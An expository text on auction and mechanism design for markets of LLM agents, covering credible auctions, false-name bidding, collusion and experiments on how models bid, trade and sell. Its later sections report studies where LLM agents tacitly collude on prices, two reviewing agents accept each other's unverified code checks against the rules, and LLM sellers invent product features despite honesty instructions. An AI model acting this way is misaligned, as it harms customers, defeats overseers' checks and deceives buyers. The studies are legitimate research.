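The English auction can take many rounds, which is a problem for online advertising auctions that must finish in milliseconds. Akbarpour and Li proved that if bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution and only the winner pays, no auction that maximises revenue can be both credible and strategyproof and also limited to one round of bids.

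Even a first-price auction can lose its credibility if the seller's own costs are secret. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) give an example in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, restated here in dollars. An item is worth either $30 or $60 to each of two bidders, with equal probability. The seller tells the first bidder that the minimum is $30 and gets a bid of $50. The seller then tells the second bidder that the minimum is $60, as an honest seller with higher costs would. Half the time the second bidder pays $60, and otherwise the seller sells to the first bidder for $50, so the seller averages $55. Announcing the minimum price publicly prevents this trick, and the English auction remains credible even without an announcement.

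### Sealed commitments and their limits

A *cryptographic commitment* hides a bid until the sender reveals it, and the sender can't change the bid in the meantime. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses commitments to run a second-price auction in two rounds. Each bidder sends a commitment to the auctioneer, who forwards all of them to everyone. The bidders then reveal their bids. By the time the auctioneer sees A's bid of $100, it is too late to make up a bid of $99.

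But the auctioneer can submit fake bids in the first round and leave them sealed if opening them would reduce its revenue. The rules can't just cancel the auction when a bid stays sealed, because a real bidder may have lost its connection. Suppose instead that bids that stay sealed are ignored, the minimum price is $1, and the only real bidder's value is equally likely to be $1 or $2. An honest auctioneer gets $1. A dishonest one submits a fake bid of $2 and opens it only if the real bid is also $2. The real bidder then pays $2 if it bid $2 and $1 if it bid $1, so the auctioneer gets $1.50 on average.

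Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who leaves a bid sealed and give the money to the winner. With a fine of $1, the dishonest auctioneer gets $2 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $1, which is no better than being honest.

For many common distributions of values, a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough. For some distributions with a small chance of enormous values, no fine is large enough, because the auctioneer can submit a series of extremely high fake bids and open them all when the real bid is lower. The auctioneer then loses the sale but pays no fines, and the rare high bids more than make up for the lost sales.

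Later designs collect the money in advance. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) extends the method to some sales of several items and requires every bid to come with a deposit that the system destroys if the bid stays sealed. A blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls, can enforce this, but it isn't essential. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that Chitra and colleagues adapted Ferreira and Weinberg's auction to any public broadcast channel.

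Outsiders can also audit an auction without seeing its program. Ng and colleagues proposed checking the bids and results for any bidder who would have done better by submitting another bidder's bid, which can't happen in a strategyproof auction. When they tried this on simulated auctions that charged winners their own bids, most detections came within the first four auctions. An invented bid of $99 would pass the check, because $99 would be the right price if the bid were real. Ng and colleagues also suggested having inspectors pose as bidders, who could catch an invented bid if they had placed all the real ones.

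### Announced rules and running code

An operator can depart from the announced rules without meaning to cheat anyone. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied AITRAP, a platform launched in October 2026 where 22 agents running on different language models earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning. On 21 October the platform announced a "tenfold" reward for extending a chain at a depth of four steps or more. The announcement was nearly right, since ten times the usual 20 credits is 200 and the bonus in the code was 180.

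The announcement was much less accurate about who would get the bonus. The code set four conditions, including that no other agent had already extended the same step and that the agent was not extending its own work. In the largest group of chains, 354 extensions met all four conditions, but only 36 earned the bonus. Lei and Lei found that another agent also had to continue the extension. None of the 301 extensions that nobody had continued earned the bonus, while 36 of the other 53 did. They could not explain why the remaining 17 did not.

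An agent that believed the announcement would have expected about 200 credits for an extension, but the average bonus was about 18 even among the 354 extensions that met the four conditions. An agent that extended its own step, perhaps for good reasons, also prevented others from earning the bonus there. The platform's rules page was out of date, and still listed 10 credits for two kinds of step after the rates had risen to 40 and 50. From 28 November the code credited 100 for every kind of step, but the page still showed the old rates.

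Lei and Lei disclose that the first author created AITRAP, which gave them full access to the data but also a stake in how the platform looks. They did not archive all of their measurements, so outsiders can't check everything. They leave the 17 unexplained cases to future work with direct access to the code, which is odd given that the first author created the platform. Bias is less of a worry than it would be if the findings made AITRAP look good.

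Evidence from one young platform can't establish how common such gaps are. But a proof that a mechanism is strategyproof applies only to the rules that actually run. If the announced rules differ from those, even a perfectly rational agent will respond to incentives that don't exist.

### Doing without a central operator

If nobody trusts a single operator, or the calculations are too large for one, the agents can run the mechanism themselves. This gives them new ways to cheat. Suppose B's bid for the loading bay reaches the city only through A's computer. A wins and pays $60 if it forwards the bid, but pays nothing if it drops the bid and nobody else bids, so a rational A drops it.

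Encrypting the bid isn't enough, because A never loses by dropping a rival's bid, whatever it contains. Sending a second copy through firm C helps, because A gains nothing by dropping its copy if C forwards the other. But if A expects C to drop its copy, A has a reason to drop its own. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, report that Monderer and Tennenholtz combined hidden bids with duplicate messages to make honest forwarding an equilibrium.

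Parkes and Shneidman assume that every agent can send its bid directly to a trusted centre, and ask whether the agents can then share the work of finding the winners and the prices. When the city auctioned the bay by the half-day, B and C won, and B owed $40, which was the $100 that A offered for the whole day minus the $60 that C's half was worth to C. If B calculates its own price, it can falsely report that the best outcome for the others without B was C using the bay alone, worth $60, and so pay nothing.

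One remedy is to divide the work so that no agent affects its own price. A and C work out what the others could have had without B, and B has no part in this. B can safely help to find the best overall allocation. Once the $100 is fixed, B's gain is the total value of the chosen allocation minus $100, so B wants that allocation to be as good as possible. The firms could post their solutions on a shared board where the centre accepts only improvements, so that nobody can replace a good solution with a worse one. (The city could also leave out the part of the price that B wants to falsify, and simply pay each firm the value that the others get. Every firm would then want every calculation done well, but the city would pay out $240 to allocate a bay worth $120.)

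Another remedy is to duplicate the work and punish mismatches:

1. The centre splits the calculation into pieces and gives each piece to two agents.
2. If their answers agree, the centre accepts them.
3. If the answers differ, the centre does that piece itself and fines whoever got it wrong, or excludes them for a while.

When two agents' answers differ, the centre has to find out who was wrong. If it fined both, one agent could threaten to answer wrongly unless the other did what it wanted. Two agents might also agree on a wrong answer, so the centre should occasionally check pieces where the answers match.

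The centre can also limit its requests to calculations about an agent's own preferences, which the agent wants to get right. In an auction with rising prices, each firm reports which half-days it would buy at the current prices. Working this out can take a lot of planning, but a wrong answer has the same effect as a false report of the firm's values, which a strategyproof rule makes unprofitable. The centre must also reject inconsistent answers, such as when a firm refuses the morning at $30 and then asks for it at $40.

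These remedies need stronger assumptions than a centralised VCG auction, where honesty is best whatever the others do. Here each agent has to expect the others to do their share. The proofs also assume that computation is no burden to the agents. A gains nothing by working out B's price, but Parkes and Shneidman assume that an agent with nothing to gain either way will do as asked. They acknowledge the tension, since there would be little reason to share out work that was no burden.

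*A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (Apt, Arbab and Ma, 2018) describes a working system with no central authority. Every player sends its reported values to all the others, and every player's computer works out the result and the payments. The system still relies on trusted local registries to decide who may join. A registry might check that a player's internet address belongs to its area, but this doesn't show that two players are different people. Apt and colleagues also assume that players don't collude.

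### One owner with several names

In the route example, VCG paid 6 to the owner of link A and 7 to the owner of link B, because the only other path cost 9. Someone who owned both links would get 9 by declaring it, but 13 by posing as two owners. VCG pays each declared owner the cost of their link plus the 4 that the path saves, so an owner who could pass the path off as ten links with ten owners would get 45.

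Using several identities in this way is called a *Sybil attack*, or *false-name bidding* in an auction. It can also change who wins. Suppose A values the loading bay at $100 for the whole day and firm D values it at $80, and neither has any use for half a day. If both bid honestly, A wins. D could instead register two names and bid $100 for the morning under one and $100 for the afternoon under the other. The two names win. Without either of them, the best the other bidders could get is $100, and with it they also get $100, so each name pays nothing. D gets the bay for free, although A values it more. (D is taking a risk. If another firm had bid $90 for the morning, D would have paid $90 for a bay worth $80 to it.)

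VCG is therefore strategyproof only if each owner submits a single bid, as *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) cites a 2004 proof by Yokoo and colleagues that no auction for bundles can be both efficient and *false-name-proof* (nobody gains by using extra names).

Designers can give up some efficiency to make an auction false-name-proof, but according to *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022), such auctions can give quite poor results. VCG may do better even though owners can cheat it. If each extra item adds less to a bidder's value than the one before, VCG achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible value. Many results of this kind assume that bidders never bid more than an item is worth to them, as D did.

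An agent can also gain from registering extra names where no money changes hands. Suppose five firms choose a depot site by taking the median of their favourites, at kilometres 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 along a road. The median is kilometre 5, but the firm that favours kilometre 9 can move it to kilometre 8 by registering two more names with the same favourite. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) lists similar attacks on reputation systems, social networks and blockchains. Methods that work when up to a third of the agents are Byzantine have the same weakness, because one attacker can register enough agents to exceed that share.

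An operator can charge a fee for each name, but the fee may also keep out honest agents. On the route, a false name earns its owner 4, and the honest owner of a single link also makes a profit of 4. A fee high enough to stop the false name would therefore drive away the honest owner too. Fees work better where honest agents gain much more from taking part than a cheat gains from an extra name.

A refundable deposit costs an honest agent little more than the temporary use of its money, but it deters only behaviour that the operator can detect. Deposits work in the sealed auctions because everyone can see when a bid was never opened. They don't deter one owner from bidding as several agents, because nobody can tell from the bids that they share an owner.

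Identity checks deal with the problem most directly, but an owner can still set up a second company or borrow a friend's name. The operator therefore has to find out who controls each bidder, as well as whether the bidder exists. This takes time and makes the system less open to strangers' agents. It seems worth doing for a large contract, but probably not for a $12 book.

### Collusion, and pricing agents that never agreed to it

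Two real firms can gain by acting as one. Suppose the loading bay is worth $100 to A and $60 to B. If both bid honestly in a second-price auction, A wins, pays $60 and gains $40, while B gains nothing. If B agrees to bid zero, A gets the bay for free and can pay B $20 in return. A then gains $80 and B gains $20, at the city's expense.

The second-price rule, which protects honest bidders from each other, also helps to hold the deal together. A still bids $100, so if B breaks its promise, B can win only by paying $100 for a bay it values at $60. In a first-price auction, A would have to bid low to profit from the deal. If A bid $10, B could break its promise and take the bay for $11. The city can limit the damage by setting a minimum price. If the minimum is $50, A pays $50 even with B's help.

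Sellers that meet repeatedly may not need an agreement to keep prices high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of LLM agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, total profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

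To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. The main results also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what would weaken collusion. Two patient agents, told to value future profits, set prices 22% above the competitive level. That figure fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor. Three patient agents set prices 36% above the competitive level, but the figure was 11% with four and 3% with five.

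Relying on the number of sellers would be risky, though. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in one market, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as possible. Sellers had a strong reason to undercut each other, since one that cut its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet four copies of Claude still captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, four copies of Gemini captured 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek captured 24%. Copies of GPT captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

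Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. A regulator that punished whichever seller raised the price would often miss the ones that profited most.

Telling the agents not to collude may not be enough either. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of LLM agents that chose how much to produce, and found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban written into the agents' instructions did not.

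Similar habits could undermine having agents check one another's work. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents reviewed each other's checks of computer code. The rules required them to see a check's full log before accepting it, but the logs never fit in the messages they could send. They earned points for correctly judging whether the other had done its job, so accepting usually earned points, and they learned to accept without the log. This is milder than a price cartel, since the agents could not accept any check without breaking the rule.

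The habit continued after Cahyono told the agents that there would be no more points. Pairs built on three different models still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. When a fresh agent replaced one of the two, the new agent followed the rule but the old one mostly went on breaking it. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit, and so did letting them send complete logs. Once they could send those logs, they rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono had planted.

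## Whether real agents behave as rational ones would

Even if an operator applies the rules exactly as announced and every bidder is a separate party, a strategyproof auction works as intended only if the bidders act in their own interest. They can fail to do so for three reasons. An agent may be unable to work out its best action in the time it has. It may misunderstand the rules and choose a strategy that suits a different auction. Or it may lack the stable preferences that the rules rely on, because its preferences shift with the wording of the question. Easier calculations help with the first problem and a clearer explanation helps with the second, but neither makes an agent's preferences stable.

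The economist Herbert Simon studied the limits on computation in the 1950s and called choice within them *bounded rationality*. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> different orders, and a computer that tried a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all. Simon argued that people who can't compare every option set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he called *satisficing*. This is often sensible, because a slightly shorter route isn't worth a late departure. But the choice then depends on which options turn up first, which wouldn't affect an agent that compared them all.

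### People who misreport when honesty pays

In laboratory second-price auctions, people often bid more than an item is worth to them, even though bidding its true value to them is always at least as good. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin as evidence. Spite could explain some of the overbidding, since a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays.

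Spite is a less likely explanation in *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that assigns students to schools or new doctors to hospitals. Each student ranks the schools and applies to the first on the list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists, until no one is rejected. A rejection doesn't harm a student's chances anywhere else, so students do best to rank the schools honestly. Yet Alex Rees-Jones found in 2018 that some applicants to the American programme for new doctors submitted rankings that didn't match their preferences, although the stakes were high and the procedure was well known.

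Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found a starker case among applicants to psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants could rank a place with a scholarship and the same place without one as separate options. The scholarship came with no conditions, but they often ranked the place without it higher. It is hard to think of a preference that would justify this ranking. More likely, they thought that asking for money would hurt their chances, as it might under other procedures.

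### Obviously strategyproof rules

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard for rules that people have to understand. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if, at any point where an agent could first depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

A sealed second-price auction does not meet this standard. Suppose the loading bay is worth $100 to firm A. At worst, an honest bid gains A nothing, while at best, a bid of $110 wins the bay for free, a gain of $100. Honesty is still the better strategy, but to see this A has to compare the two bids separately for each bid a rival might make.

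Now suppose a clock shows a rising price, and each firm decides only whether to stay in or leave, until one is left. At $70, the worst A can do by staying until $100 is to gain nothing, which is also the best it can do by leaving. Once the price passes $100, A gains nothing by leaving and can only lose by staying. At each price, A can see the right choice without considering its rivals.

Li tested the idea on groups of four people who divided four money prizes. In one version, each person secretly ranked the prizes, and a computer gave each person, in order of priority, the highest prize left on their list. In the other, they took turns to pick. Everyone could see how much each prize was worth, so the right ranking put the largest sum first. Even so, 36% of the ranking games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had chosen correctly, compared with 7% of the turn-taking games.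 People also bid closer to what the item was worth to them in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. A spiteful bidder would stay in too long in a clock auction too, so confusion probably explains more of the overbidding than spite does.

Designers can't always use such rules. Zhu and colleagues note that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategyproof version for arbitrary school priorities. A clock auction is also too slow for online advertising.

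*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) examines a weaker standard, under which an agent must be able to find its best strategy by comparing each option only with its neighbours. Suppose A considers raising a sealed bid from $70 to $71. The change matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly $70, in which case A wins the bay and gains $30. Each such step is worth taking until the bid reaches $100, and none is after that. Sealed second-price auctions and deferred acceptance both meet this standard. An agent that reasons in small steps can therefore find the honest strategy if it knows which rule sets the price.

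### Random traders

Some markets work well even when the traders don't reason. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that named prices at random. They used a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when a bid and an offer cross. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. One set of programs could name any price from 1 to 200. Another set also chose at random but could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid above its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost.

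Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. These are the results from five markets with different values and costs:

| Traders | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs with no limit | 49% | 78% | 90% |
| Random programs that could not trade at a loss | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| People | 90% | 98% | 100% |

The ban on losses kept every trade's price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, so every trade created some gain. Buyers with higher values tended to bid higher and so trade first. The market lost efficiency when a buyer with a lower value displaced one with a higher value, but this mostly happened between buyers whose values were close.

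It is debatable whether the market's rules produced this result. Refusing to trade at a loss is a limited form of rationality, and Gode and Sunder could impose it because they had assigned the values and costs themselves. The operator of a marketplace for strangers' agents doesn't know what an item is worth to each agent's owner. The operator can stop an agent from spending more than its deposit, but not from paying $80 for something worth $60 to the agent's owner.

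The result also depends on traders getting many chances to bid. Suppose firms A and B, which value the loading bay at $100 and $60, each submit one sealed bid, chosen at random between zero and their own value. B wins 30% of the time, so the bay produces $88 of value on average instead of $100.

### The case for treating language models as rational

The argument for modelling LLM agents as rational starts from their training, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score. One might therefore expect the model to behave as if it were pursuing a goal. Rauba and colleagues recommend the economist's model of delegation, in which each agent maximises its own utility. They cite tests in which models deceived their supervisors, and argue that goals at odds with the supervisor's can arise during training without anyone intending them.

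But even if training makes a model good at pursuing something, that may not be its owner's gain. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that a model trained to be agreeable may therefore concede too early in a negotiation or accept the other side's framing. A designer who offers such an agent more money for its owner may be offering something its training gave it little reason to pursue.

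Another objection is that an LLM agent's preferences may depend on its prompt. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models, including proprietary ones from leading developers, on choices between investments with different average returns and risks. Each model had to answer with a single letter. A language model gives every possible next word or letter i a score u<sub>i</sub> and chooses it with probability

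P(i) = exp(u<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(u<sub>j</sub>/τ)

Here τ, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice is. If two options' scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Economists use the same formula for people whose choices are partly random, with utilities in place of the scores. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for models with published weights, and estimated the scores of other models from repeated choices.

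The models were close to rational in several respects. Their choices were almost never circular, and they avoided investments that were worse in both return and risk. All were risk-averse, though to different degrees. But moving an option to another place on the list could change how a model valued it. Adding a third investment that nobody should want could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts seldom reversed a clear preference and mattered mostly when two options were nearly equal. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so the results describe their immediate choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from earlier studies, in which language models looked rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

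Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that VCG fails for agents whose ranking of two outcomes can reverse with the prompt, because VCG assumes that each agent has one valuation to report. Guo's proof reverses the sign of the payment, so it doesn't establish the claim, and an honest report is still best for any fixed valuation. But the worry is reasonable, because the owner needs the agent to report what the outcome is worth to the owner, and an agent whose answer depends on the prompt may not.

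### Bids by old and new models

In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether LLM agents bid honestly in a sealed second-price auction. Three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The researchers ran 30 trials with each of two models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| The item went to the bidder who valued it most | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The winning bid was truthful | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
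| Range of winning bids | 75 to 100 | Always 90 |

The models did not differ in who won, because the bidders' values were so far apart that the untruthful bids did not change the outcome. A bidder that valued the item at 90 could bid 75 and still beat a bid of 65. If the second bidder had valued the item at 85, some of those untruthful bids would have lost.

Both models were far from the frontier when they were tested. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues studied a wider range of models in auctions where three bidders had values drawn at random from $0 to $49. They first tested four older models, chosen because these still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. All four bid too little on average, whereas people usually bid too much.

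The models wrote a short plan before each bid, most commonly to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but GPT-4o followed much the same plan whatever the rules were. When the winner paid the highest bid, it bid 82% of its value on average, compared with two thirds in equilibrium. When the winner paid the second-highest or the third-highest bid, it bid 88%, compared with equilibrium bids of its full value and twice its value, respectively.

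Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models, which did far better. The bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 differed from their values by only about three cents on average, and many of the models' plans included a correct argument that honest bidding is best. Stronger models have since come out, and if they bid badly in an auction this simple, limited computation is unlikely to be the reason.

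But some of these models could still misread the rules. Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids, a kind of description economists had proposed to make it easier to see why bidders should be honest. Claude Sonnet 5 then went from exactly honest bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly worked out the equilibrium of a first-price auction, but it was not in a first-price auction. A more capable model can act more thoroughly on a mistake about the rules.

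### Simpler rules and plainer explanations

Li's remedy also works for language models. Zhu and colleagues ran the same auctions with a rising clock, and this brought all four older models closer to their values. These are the average differences between bid and value, in dollars:

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
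| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

A designer who has to keep sealed bids may be able to reduce errors by explaining the rules better. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. In deferred acceptance, explaining that a rejection only sends a student to the next choice cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs of schools from 4.2% to 0.2%. Neither auction improvement is quite statistically significant after correcting for the twenty changes of wording the researchers tried.

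More reasoning did not reliably help. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to think about what their opponents might bid, the models' errors grew from $3.16 to $3.93. This is unsurprising, because a bidder in a second-price auction does not need to predict other bids. Asking for the worst case of each bid made the models write about worst cases far more often but barely changed their bids. Bids improved after the note about winning and paying, although none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. An operator who judged the models' understanding by their explanations would have been misled in the last two cases.

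Using a clock auction doesn't remove the problem of wording either. The price at which Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out was about four times as far from its value under one description of the bidders' values as under another.

### Agents that shop and haggle

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents have more to decide than a bidder in a single auction, who chooses only one number. Customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and then pay for an order. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know which deal would have been best for each customer. The best models came close to the ideal when the search returned the right businesses, but did much worse in larger markets. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better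 offer.

This looks like Simon's satisficing. It may do little harm to one customer in a hurry, but if most customers' agents behave this way, businesses have reason to compete on speed instead of quality. A market designer could remove this incentive by collecting proposals for a minute and showing them all at once in random order.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, each employee told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a budget of $100. The agents then traded on a messaging platform without further instructions. In the run whose deals were honoured with real exchanges, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

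Anthropic also ran the market three more times for comparison. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the larger model used in the other runs. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For items that sold in more than one run, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12.

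The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as the others did, averaging 4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be chance. This weakens one reason for assuming that agents are rational, namely that owners will replace an agent that earns them too little. Owners can do that only if they know it is earning too little, and here they would have needed to see the results of the other runs to know.

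Instructions about bargaining style also made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive haggling got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either. The participants were colleagues trading household goods, so the result may not carry over to firms with more at stake. But it suggests that an owner who chooses a strategy for an LLM agent may not get the results of that strategy.

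### Sellers that lie despite a penalty

A rational seller stops lying when lies cost more than they earn. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether LLM sellers do the same, in markets built from real product catalogues with 30 sellers in each. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and the listings of rival sellers, then wrote its own listing. A claim counted as false if the full catalogue record did not support it. The four models tested were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is now near the frontier.

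When the sellers were under pressure to win sales, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Rewording the instructions in six ways didn't reliably help. LLM buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time, and nearly always when the listing had several invented features.

The platform in this experiment can't check claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation, and therefore its sales, by

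P = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. Complaints up to the threshold τ, about 7.5%, carry no penalty, because even an honest seller receives some. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a high reputation, because customers are slower to doubt a seller they trust. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a strong flat penalty with no threshold.

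The penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote, but it protected buyers by sending fewer of them to the liars. The sellers became more honest only when software added a short note after each fall in their score, with a request to reconsider what they had recently changed. When the sellers had a memory of the note, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. When told in every round that false claims reduced their reputation and sales, the sellers wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the claims they added were still false.

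Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because the note didn't mention honesty and sellers that faced no penalty never received the note. That description seems fair, but a rational seller would not have needed the note. In an open market, the platform could send a note with each new rating, and the seller's owner would decide whether the agent read it. An owner has reason to let the agent read it when the penalty costs more than the lies bring in.

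The researchers also told some sellers to lie as much as they could without crossing the threshold. A rational seller would mislead about 2% of buyers this way. The LLM sellers misjudged the limit, misled 24% to 35% of buyers, and lost their reputations. A designer who assumes that cheats are rational can therefore underestimate the harm they do.

### Checking messages against the protocol

Albayaydh and Zhao also tested the message-checking software they propose for A2A. It sends messages that break the rules back to the sender. It lets legal but odd messages through but marks them, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one.

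They tried it on a bargaining task. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their total is 400, while an even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the best result. There were 30 trials in each condition:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: share of the best total | Llama 4 Scout: share of the best total |
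|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format with checking | 78% | 83% |

These averages cover only the trials where the program detected an agreement, which was at least 90% of the free conversations and all of the others. Checking made the results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but barely changed the averages. Most of the improvement for Llama 4 Scout came from the fixed format. Even with checking, the agents did little better than an even split, because the rules allow an even split.

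The checking software was also running in the auction test, but Llama 3.1 8B bid truthfully in only one of 30 trials. Like any gateway, the software can't distinguish a truthful bid from any other valid bid.

### Testing a mechanism on the models that will use it

Proofs about a mechanism don't show how a particular model will behave in it, so the operator has to test the model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, use VCG payments to assign requests to LLM agents with different owners. They prove that clients do best to bid truthfully, and they assume that the serving agents report their costs honestly, since the platform can estimate those costs from usage. But the clients can also be agents, and the models behind them may not bid truthfully even though it is in their interest.

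Such a test is practical because most owners rent their models from a few developers. An operator can run the common models through the auction before opening it, and again when a new version comes out. The test should compare bids with the values the agents were given, since the two Llama models looked identical when judged by who won. It should include close values, where a small error changes the winner, and vary the owner's instructions and the description of the rules. Telling the older models to avoid risk raised their average bidding error from $3.20 to $4.71, although the best bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on the bidder's attitude to risk.

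An operator who asks a model the same question repeatedly gets less evidence than the same number of independent trials would give. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed second-price auctions, about 40% of the plans were exact copies of another plan by the same model in the same situation, so thirty trials with the same values may amount to only a few independent ones.

Owners can avoid some of these errors by giving the model less to do. In a second-price auction, the model can estimate what the item is worth, and a one-line program can submit that figure as the bid. This prevents the model from bidding as if the auction were a first-price one. The estimate may still depend on how the owner asks for it, which the owner can check by asking in several ways. If the answers range from $60 to $100, the owner should set the figure instead.
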